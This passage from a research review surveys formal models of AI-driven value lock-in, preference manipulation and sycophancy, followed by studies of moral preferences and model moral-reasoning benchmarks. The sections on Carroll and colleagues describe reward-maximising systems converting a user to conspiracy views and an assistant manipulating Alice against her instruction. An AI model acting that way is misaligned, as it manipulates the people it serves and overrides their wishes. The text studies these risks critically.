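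A more extreme run shifted E by 1.5 units at step 30 and ended at step 150. The population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α at 0.5 was still far from E at the end, and the paper describes it as trapped. But the paper also contains a proof that every such displacement eventually dies away for any positive parameter values. For a single user at the default settings, the remaining gap halves about every 32 steps at α = 0.1 and about every 89 steps at α = 0.5. After 120 steps, roughly 6 per cent of the gap remains in the first case and 37 per cent in the second. Lock-in in this model is therefore a long delay, and a longer run would have shown the second population recovering too.

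The "trust trap" explains why users put up with the delay. In the model, a person relies on her assistant with probability exp(−γ*g*²), where *g* is the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them, and γ is 5 by default. The distance to E does not affect this probability. Under steady drift *g* is *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α, so at the default settings she delegates 99.8 per cent of the time whether she is 40 steps behind the world or 120, and she couldn't tell which from her dealings with the assistant. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape, because a flattering assistant hides part of the gap she could otherwise notice.

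Two extensions make the lag worse. In one, the assistant also filters what the user finds out about the world. If half of the information she learns from comes from the assistant's picture of her, her lag at α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90. This filtering would put her 50 steps behind even if the assistant had no direct influence on her values. In the other extension, institutions respond to what people currently value, so a population that changes slowly also slows change in the conditions it is adapting to. If institutions move 5 per cent of the way towards the average citizen at each step, society changes at a fraction of the speed that outside forces alone would produce: half when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

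### How much rests on the assumptions

The model defines E as right, so a user who lags behind it is always worse off. If society began persecuting a group, the equations would give the lowest utility to the people slowest to join in. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that E is right fails when society changes for the worse, for instance when human rights protections erode, and that holding people to their earlier values might then protect them.

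The name "alignment strength" for α can mislead, because the assistant in the model carries out delegated tasks faithfully whatever α is. Similarly, a good travel agent can follow a client's wishes exactly without changing them. The theorem that utility falls steadily as α rises is therefore about influence towards a person's own past, and it gives no reason to build assistants that serve people's values less faithfully.

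The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, but real assistants may not. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments showing that AI can change minds, including one in which short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average. That experiment is good evidence that AI can influence people, but it moved them away from long-held beliefs, not towards them as the model assumes. Another extension of the model seems closer to this result. In it, the developer gives every assistant the same fixed values, and users feel a constant pull towards those values even when the world doesn't change. With a moderate pull, two groups whose best values are +1 and −1 end up at +0.5 and −0.5, so this version predicts that opinions will become more alike rather than lag behind changes in the world.

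A lag of 120 steps also requires values to drift in one direction for hundreds of steps. Growing concern for the environment might be such a trend, but a fashion that comes and goes is not. In their simulations of gradual change, Tomašev and colleagues draw the direction of drift at random, so many of the movements cancel. For a single user under the same rules, with a new direction at each step and λ = 0.1, the typical lag still grows with influence, but only from about 3 steps of drift with no influence to 4 at α = 0.1 and 7.5 at α = 0.5. The model also doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so we would have to measure how fast people and their assistants change to know whether 120 steps means four months or a lifetime.

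Faster updating also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. People's moral preferences can be unstable over short periods, and an assistant that learned very quickly would adjust to every passing mood. Tomašev and colleagues expect that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth. They also propose lowering α and raising λ whenever the user has fallen behind E, which works well in simulation. But the assistant would have to know how far the user is from E, and an assistant that knew E could tell her about it. In practice, they say, developers would need proxy signals for the gap, which brings back the problem of imperfect proxies.

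Besides updating too slowly, personal assistants may hold people back by satisfying their current preferences too well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that this may remove the friction that leads people to rethink their preferences. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, it would lower *w*, the speed at which a person learns from experience. Halving *w* doubles the lag from 20 to 40 steps even when α is 0. In that case, faster updating doesn't reduce the lag, because the assistant's picture of the person didn't cause it.

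There is some evidence that an assistant's accumulated understanding of a user can cause problems. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets this understanding override the user's current instruction without her permission. The first of its three studies draws on selected public reports of everyday use. Because these reports were selected, they can show that the failure occurs but not how often. The failure they describe is also more overt than the one in the model, where the user's own values change more slowly and she never gives the instruction.

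### Counting the same belief twice

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the extra gap that a sudden shock opens always closes eventually. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which a population's mistake becomes permanent. Its model concerns beliefs that can be true or false. One language model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number μ. The people do not talk to each other. At every step each person takes a new measurement with some random error, so her private evidence keeps improving.

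She then combines this evidence with the language model's latest estimate, giving the estimate more weight the higher its stated precision and the greater her trust in it, λ₂. The language model learns from everyone's combined beliefs and gives each person a weight of λ₁. She mistakes the estimate for independent evidence, although it already contains what she believed earlier. She therefore counts her own belief again, the language model learns the result, and she and everyone else count it once more.

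A belief that travels from the people to the language model and back returns with its weight multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 0.9, one piece of evidence and all its repetitions add up to at most ten times its original weight (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and fresh measurements eventually outweigh them. If the product is 1.1, old evidence doubles in weight about every seven round trips, while new evidence arrives at a constant rate. The random errors in the earliest measurements then never average out, and everybody becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 when the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is higher.

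With 101 agents and both trust values at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or exactly 1. At that value the group still converges on the truth, though it becomes overconfident on the way. Raising either trust value to 0.11 makes the error permanent.

The symbol λ means different things in the two papers. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, λ is how fast an assistant updates its picture of one user, and a higher λ reduces the harm. In Qiu and colleagues' model, λ₁ and λ₂ are degrees of trust, and higher trust causes the harm. The remedies also conflict less than they seem to. Learning more readily from users helps in the first model and does harm in the second, but the first is about learning what a user wants and the second is about learning facts. A person is usually the best authority on what she wants, so an assistant should keep up with her. She does not have the same authority on μ,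 and a language model that learns facts from people who learned them from the same model is learning from its own earlier answers.

Qiu and colleagues caution against taking the threshold literally, because people give each member of a large group less weight. On a literal reading, a chatbot with a hundred million users would exceed the threshold even with very little trust. If the language model instead averaged its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂ however many users there were, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence.

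The model also leaves out most of what corrects mistakes in ordinary life. The people in it never learn that the estimate contains their own views, and they never compare their views with each other. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking, and abilities that language models acquire from sources other than people, work against lock-in, but they leave open how these would interact with the loop. In the model, strong mutual trust and undetected double counting provably lead to permanent error, but other kinds of evidence are needed to establish how far either occurs among real users.

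### A hundred simulated people and four arguments

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano, to see what the loop might look like in ordinary language. They took four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds: whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future young people, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

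Each agent began with a written opinion. In every round an "authority", played by the same language model, read all the opinions and published a summary belief. The agents were told to regard the authority as an expert and trust it to a set degree, such as "high trust", and they revised their opinions after consulting it. Another model, GPT-4.1, then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

After 200 rounds, nearly all the agents had converged, and on every topic they ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started in two camps with an average close to 0.5 and finished around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs. Some agents switched sides completely, while others shifted to hedging, blaming several causes at once. Qiu and colleagues found that hedging was more common with some language models than with others.

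It is unsurprising that the agents agreed, because they had to consult a single source they were told to trust and received no new information from outside. The position they agreed on is more interesting. Simple averaging would have left the Ginsburg group in the middle, so the language model must have added something when it summarised or revised opinions, though this could be a quirk of one small model. The simulation shows opinions becoming less varied, which Qiu and colleagues treat as an early sign of lock-in, but it doesn't test the theorem about false beliefs because none of these questions has a known answer like μ. The researchers also looked for a loss of variety in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT, and call that evidence preliminary.

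### Systems that gain by changing what people want

In both earlier models, people's values or beliefs go wrong as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues ask what a system would do if changing people's preferences raised its score. They extend the standard mathematical description of a decision-making agent, in which a fixed reward function scores each action. In their version, the score also depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, and the system's actions can change θ.

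In their example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, Bob rates being shown one at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system's reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step, much as a recommender is rewarded for each click. Showing him conspiracy videos then yields −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one, for a total of 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. For any run longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward is therefore to convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start. This can happen without the system planning to manipulate anyone, because Bob's tastes are part of the environment and training favours whatever sequence of actions yields the most reward.

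Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible states of mind, where one action switches them from the first to the second and nothing switches them back. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough period makes the switch. This holds however small the advantage is, because over enough time it outweighs any initial loss of reward.

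No single planning horizon removes every incentive for a system to influence people. Planning only for the short term removes some, since a system that looks one step ahead gains nothing by using that step to convert Bob, but it creates others. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted recommender will choose it and a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

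These results describe which policy would score best, and training may never find that policy. The examples are also deliberately tiny. They establish that an objective can reward a system for causing preferences to shift, which the rest of the argument depends on. Experiments are needed to show whether real systems learn to do this.

### Whose preferences count

An obvious response is to judge the system by a different version of Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this. They also test several on a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step of it at −10.

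| Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later ratings repay the first objection |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even in a single step, because only the converted Bob gets to judge |
| The person at the start | A Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist has to stay one, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
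| The person he would have become without the system | Derek still becomes an unhappy poet, and nobody gets help to improve on the path they were already on |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as with no system | For Bob, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

A system that judges by a person's starting preferences can still have reason to change what that person wants, even though this seems the safest of these approaches because later preferences never count. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and then recovers by chance, the best policy by his starting preferences is to convert him again. Retraining the system on his latest wishes might not help, because a converted Bob would ask to remain as he is. In Derek's case, fully satisfying his original ambition requires turning him into somebody who does not share it.

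Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF comes closest to using the values a person holds at the end of an interaction, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattery or an air of authority therefore scores as well as one that wins them over on its merits. This is one explanation of sycophancy, though their analysis shows only that the training would reward it.

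The last row of the table is ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. It allows a system to influence a person as long as every version of that person the system could bring about would accept the result over having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without harming another. This protects every version, but it often rules out any action by the system. The difficulty arises even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows exactly what each version would want. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first resolving the philosophical questions this raises.

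### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD, so in realistic cases ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They also reject the aim of leaving preferences untouched. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. All of these change over time, and people form them partly by interacting with tools and with each other. An assistant that someone uses every day will influence that person's preferences whether its developers intend it or not.

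They propose that a system should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits. It should not set her layers of preference against each other, as happens when longer hours at work undermine the family life the income was meant to support. She should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

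The limit on influence is the most concrete. Kanwal and Tran compare the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, add up the distance between the two over time, and require the total to stay below a budget B. A second threshold limits the distance at any one step. By this measure, preventing change also counts as influence. Tomašev and colleagues' user trails the world by 40 steps with an assistant and 20 without one, so the assistant has moved her 20 steps from where she would have been, although it only held her back. Lock-in and induced preference shifts therefore both count as departures from the same baseline, although they look like opposites.

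Much then depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that comparison with no intervention fails when a person's existing path already includes addiction or discrimination, because it would preserve the harm. They also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance between them, and where to set the limits, so developers cannot yet implement the proposal.

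The endorsement limit, one of the five, is weak because Kanwal and Tran define endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, which Carroll and colleagues found to be the version most open to abuse. Once converted, Bob would endorse the change, so the other limits would have to stop the system. They might in his case, because conspiracy theories are usually false and the change is large. But a slow change that involved no factual error and stayed within the budget would pass.

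### When a changed value is a harm

The mathematics cannot settle this question. If Bob's conspiracy videos were replaced with reading lessons for a boy who hates them for the first week and loves books ever after, the ratings would still be −100 and then +100, and the best policy would be the same, but most people would now want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, noting that another story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. The cases differ in whether the new state of mind is better, which the formal description does not include.

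Parents, schools and therapists change people's values on purpose, so a change is not harmful merely because somebody caused it. Some cases are still fairly clear. If a new preference depends on a false belief, as Bob's does, one can check the facts and ask what he would want without that belief. If a person asked for the change in advance, for example by hiring a coach to make her enjoy running, there is little to object to if she gets what she asked for.

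The case of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, is harder. Carroll and colleagues imagine that the assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly content, but her earlier self would have been horrified. If human values are what people would defend on reflection, it matters whether she would still defend her new attitude after learning what the assistant had done and what her diet was doing to her. There is no established test for this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists as an open question how to tell whether an AI agent is giving genuine moral help or subtly manipulating the person.

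The case of the woman whose feed has taught her to dislike her neighbours may be harder still, because every clip may have been accurate and she may stand by her dislike. If she still wants to live on good terms with them, two of her values now conflict, and she has lost something by her own standards. If she no longer wants that, she has no complaint, and the claim that she is worse off depends on comparing her with the person she would have been without the feed. That comparison requires knowing how much her values would have changed anyway.

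## Studies of how much human values vary and change

The formal models do not specify how much people's values differ or how fast each person's values change. If everyone ranked the same things in the same order and never revised that ranking, a designer would only need to write it down once. Researchers have tried to measure both the differences and the changes, usually by asking people to choose between two strangers' lives or between several chatbot answers.

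### Forty million decisions about a runaway car

The largest of these studies, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, but somebody would die either way, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The dilemmas varied nine things: whether those at risk were people or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low status, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or not, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

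For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often players spared characters who had it than characters who did not. For youth the difference was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so players saved the younger group about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for people over animals and for more lives over fewer. The preferences for women and for pedestrians were weak.

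About 490,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these had a sizeable effect on any preference, and none reversed one. But an average can hide disagreement, so this is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks. The same 0.49 would result if a quarter of players always favoured the old and the rest always favoured the young, or if everyone favoured the young but let another feature, such as crossing illegally, override age in a quarter of cases. Players would share the value only in the second case.

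Countries differed more clearly. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Southern players cared less than others about saving humans over pets and more about saving women and fit people. Players in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

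Most of these differences are in the strength of people's preferences, not their direction. A single worldwide set of weights would therefore fit some countries badly even if its list of values were complete. How much that matters depends on the size of the error. In the earlier example of the four-attribute feed, moderate errors in the weights did little damage.

### What a forced choice leaves out

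The game did not let players answer that age or sex should not count. Players shown a man on one side and a woman on the other had to kill one of them, and millions of slight preferences add up to an apparent rule. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from this format. When researchers add the option to treat people equally, many participants choose it.

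This objection is persuasive for sex, fitness and status, where the preferences were already weaker. It also applies to the preference for the young, and a German ethics commission proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. The objection is weaker against the preference for saving more lives, because a person can regard all lives as equal and still want to save five rather than one.

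The players were also volunteers. Inside Science, a science news service, pointed out that they needed internet access and were not carefully sampled. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent each country, but reply that their results match other research on culture. The more a country differs from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its players differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is a fair reason to believe the differences between countries are real. It does not show that players thought carefully about their answers, because snap reactions can also vary with culture.

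If human values are what people would defend on reflection, the game at best measured something close to them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) warns that using the answers to check whether a car decides rightly treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Awad himself told Inside Science that experts need not cater to public preferences, especially ones they find problematic.

### Disagreement about chatbots' answers

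*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. In late 2023, they described how they wanted an AI to behave and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about the participant's values and some about a controversial issue.

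Nearly all participants wanted models to be factually accurate, fluent and helpful. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average importance of these qualities was between 86 and 89. Participants were far more divided over whether a model should reflect their values, with answers spread widely on both sides of an average of 54. No model was the favourite of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular one had a 45 per cent chance of being chosen over three others picked at random, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

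Some of this disagreement has causes other than values, since one person may just like longer answers and people also rate imprecisely. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and had them both rate and rank the same four conversations in one sitting. The two methods agreed on a person's favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time. The participants' values did not change within that sitting, so some of the disagreement between raters must also come from imprecision.

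PRISM-X also tested how much it helps to adapt a model to each person. The researchers trained one model on everyone's ratings from 2023 and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. When participants compared single replies from four models without knowing which was which, they preferred the individually adapted model in 31.8 per cent of trials and the pooled one in 28.5 per cent. After full conversations, the adapted model scored about 1.5 points higher out of 100. It should have won easily if people's values differed too much for one shared model to serve them, so this result counts against the stronger versions of that claim. However, the models were small and had only about 45 ratings per person to learn from.

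*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), however, found that when people chose which patient should get a scarce kidney, models of individual participants predicted the choices better than models of groups did. The results probably differ because choosing between two patients forces people to trade one value against another, while two answers to a recipe request differ mostly in usefulness.

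The way developers collect preferences can also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the answers of many leading language models vary much less than people's preferences do, so the usual methods of collecting preferences miss the differences. If every available answer about taxation takes the same position, a conservative and a socialist can only choose the better written one, which reveals nothing about their politics. A value can therefore be missing from the training signal even when developers ask a wide range of people. The paper also reports that a different method of sampling candidate answers helped standard training learn these differences.

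### The same kidney question, asked again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for change within individuals. Participants read descriptions of two imaginary patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features: dependants, years of life to be gained, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of organ rejection. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

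On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The measure cannot exceed 50 per cent, and someone who answered a comparison six times by tossing a coin would get the less common result only about 34 per cent of the time on average. The rate for the most difficult comparisons was therefore more than half the rate expected from random answers.

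Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions matched less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The study splits participants at the median on each measure of stability, so about half count as unstable on each measure by definition. By this method, 147 people were stable on both measures and 153 (38 per cent) were unstable on both. These counts show that the two measures are correlated, but they do not estimate what share of people changed their values or how they decide.

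The researchers then trained a small neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. This is unsurprising, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict. Training on one session and predicting later ones is a better test of whether a model becomes outdated. For the least stable group, errors rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four sets of models. The published regression for models trained on the first session implies a rise over four further sessions of roughly 4 percentage points for the least stable group and 2 for the most stable. Most of the difference between the groups was therefore present from the start, and only a small part developed as the models aged.

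*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier studies with far fewer people but more sessions. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three lopsided comparisons, but changed it 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three contested ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six. Careless clicking does not explain these changes, because participants went back less than 2 per cent of the time when asked to confirm each choice. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones on the contested comparisons.

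Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to the same person's separate sessions and found that the models agreed on only about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, as if people changed their minds about a fifth of cases within days. To check how much of this change was real, they also simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error. The models of those participants' sessions agreed on only 88 or 89 per cent of pairs, so more than half of the apparent change came from the difficulty of inferring a rule from 60 answers. The remaining change was still considerable, given that models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, only about six points less than models of one person on two different days.

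The two papers share a method and several authors, so they are not fully independent. Participants in both were members of the public answering questions about hypothetical patients. Doctors who make such decisions professionally might answer more consistently.

### Telling a change of mind from a slip

Suppose one participant sees the same pair of patients six times and chooses A, A, A, B, B, B, while another chooses A, B, A, B, A, B. The measure of stability gives both 50 per cent, although the first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems undecided. A genuine change of mind should last and carry over to similar cases, and the person should stand by it when shown both answers. Answers vary randomly even within one session, so asking the same question twice in a session helps to measure this noise. Only the extra change between sessions needs another explanation.

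Fatigue and learning are harder to separate. Keswani and colleagues found that their steadier participants relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out, after a hundred choices, what mattered to them. A tired person should return to her old way of choosing after a rest, while someone who has learned should not, but with five sessions in little more than a week, the two effects could easily mix. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Those reasons are also imperfect evidence, because the steadiest participants tended to report that more features mattered to them than their choices reflected.

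People can answer inconsistently without changing their values. Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most when the weights they seemed to apply made the two patients nearly equal. A person who thinks two patients equally deserving can choose a different one each day without contradicting herself. The choice still matters to the patients, and a hospital that learned its policy from a single answer would be mistaking an arbitrary choice for a settled preference.

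When a person's answers vary, the right response for a system depends on the cause. If she gives her real view 85 per cent of the time and her slips are independent, the majority of five answers will match that view about 97 per cent of the time. The same method fails if she changes her mind after the third answer, because the majority of A, A, A, B, B is the view she has given up. In that case, the system should follow her latest answers. If she is tired, the earlier answers are better, and if she is still learning what she thinks, the system should wait. If she is indifferent, it should not invent a preference, and a public rule or a lottery could decide instead. A single speed of updating, like the λ in Tomašev and colleagues' model, cannot be right for all these cases.

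### Change over years

Studies that last two weeks cannot detect slow change, but PRISM-X surveyed 530 people in late 2023 and again in September 2025. Over that period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92.0 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half (46.8 per cent) edited it, by about 120 characters on average, or roughly a short sentence. The only preference that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent of participants.

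This is good evidence that people's wishes for AI can stay much the same while their use of it changes completely. It probably overstates the stability somewhat, because agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than writing a new one, and about two thirds of the original participants did not return. It also covers only how people want a chatbot to behave, and someone can want accurate and polite answers for twenty years while their views on marriage or religion change.

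Long-term research also finds that people's basic values are fairly stable. Yet public attitudes sometimes change a lot. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in the mid-1990s, and most supported it by the early 2020s. Both findings can be true because a person may have cared about fairness and family throughout and changed her mind about what they require. It therefore matters whether designers build an AI system around people's basic values or their current opinions. A system built in 1995 to respect fairness and family could have adapted as her views changed, unlike one built to repeat her opinions at the time.

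A society's values can also change even if no individual's do, as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. An assistant that follows one user would then need no correction, but a rule that a ministry or company based on a survey of the whole population would slowly become wrong. Awad and colleagues expected that their results might become outdated for another reason, because people may feel differently once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people.

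### Disagreement without injury

None of these studies observed a system harming anybody. For example, no real patient was denied a kidney because a neural network mispredicted someone's answer. Kirk and colleagues used their 2023 data to work out what happens when only one group chooses the model that everyone gets. When they drew the choosers only from white Americans, non-white participants tended to give the chosen model a lower average rating or were less likely to have it as their favourite. But someone who would have rated another chatbot a few points higher has not necessarily been harmed.

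These studies also do not show that users would be unable to correct a system that misread their values. A chatbot can ask what someone wants, and a navigation app can offer both a scenic route and a fast one. People are more exposed when they have no chance to correct the system, as might be true of a patient on a transplant list.

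## Tests of whether current models understand human values

Researchers test whether language models understand human values by asking them moral questions and comparing their answers with people's. Good answers weaken any claim that a model will cause harm because it doesn't know what people care about. They are much weaker evidence of what the model will do when it has a task to finish.

### Predicting people's choices

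Early tests treated moral understanding as the ability to predict people's moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the Delphi experiment, in which researchers trained a model on 1.75 million such judgements. Most came from educated crowd workers in the United States, so a model that predicts them well has learned what one group of people thinks.

Later tests reuse the runaway-car dilemmas of Awad and colleagues, which people in many countries have answered. Developers are less likely to have deliberately trained their models on these dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match those people's preferences more closely. The improvement follows a power law, so each doubling in size removes roughly the same proportion of the remaining mismatch.

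A model can match people well overall and still differ from them widely on single questions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o models were close to the players on sex and on the number of lives at stake, but not on several other features. The table converts the paper's effect sizes into the share of dilemmas in which the models and the players each spared the group named first.

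| Choice | Players | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 80% | 95% |
| Law-abiding people over jaywalkers | 70% | 90% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 55% | more than 75% |
| Young over old | 75% | 60% |

In the first three rows, the models lean the same way as the players but more strongly, a pattern that *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes. The models may still understand the players' values, because they had to choose who should live, not estimate how many people would agree. A committee that knew 70 per cent of its members favoured law-abiding pedestrians would favour them every time if it put each case to a vote. But the exaggeration matters to anyone who holds the less common view, which prevailed in 30 per cent of the players' decisions and only 10 per cent of the models'.

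Majority voting cannot explain the last row, where the models' preference is weaker than the players'. Training may have discouraged the models from ranking people by age. The German ethics commission recommended that cars not rank people by age either, so in this case the models may be closer than the players to what people would defend on reflection.

### Advice compared with an ethicist's

Several studies have asked people to rate the advice chatbots give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by undergraduates and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The raters rated GPT-4's more highly.

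Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT models with both ordinary people and an expert, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. First, 501 American adults rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo and from other people, and they rated the model's slightly higher. Then 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

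The ratings may partly reflect how the advice was written. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which the researchers thought could explain some of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, also attributes the earlier result to style. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such tests should be treated with some skepticism because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. They have no known correct answers, so raters can only say which advice seems better.

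Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed two of these weaknesses. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style and used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release, because some of the dilemmas in the GPT-4o study may have been in that model's training data. In addition to 100 people from an online panel, they recruited raters who knew more about ethics, namely 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy.

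Participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and the professional's about equally useful, differing by 0.11 on a seven-point scale. Those who saw both replies, without knowing the source, chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The online panel showed the clearest preference, at 59.6 per cent. The experts chose GPT-4's reply 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. One can reasonably conclude that GPT-4's advice was not obviously worse than a professional's, even to professionals. The study came out in March 2026, but this part dates from the autumn of 2023, so it probably understates what newer models can do.

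These raters were also judging advice about other people's dilemmas. A reader can judge whether a reply to a letter about an inheritance is thoughtful without knowing whether the advice suited the family. The letters are also fluent and contain most of the relevant facts, while a chatbot user may leave out the most important one.

### Listing what matters in a dilemma

In 2025, Chiu and colleagues built MoReBench, which tests more directly whether models' answers cover the considerations that philosophers notice. For each dilemma, a philosopher wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. Even the best models fell well short of meeting all the criteria.

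In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had to list everything relevant, while the models had to write an essay, and a good essay leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore also asked the models to list criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Score of its open answer | Score of its list |
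|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

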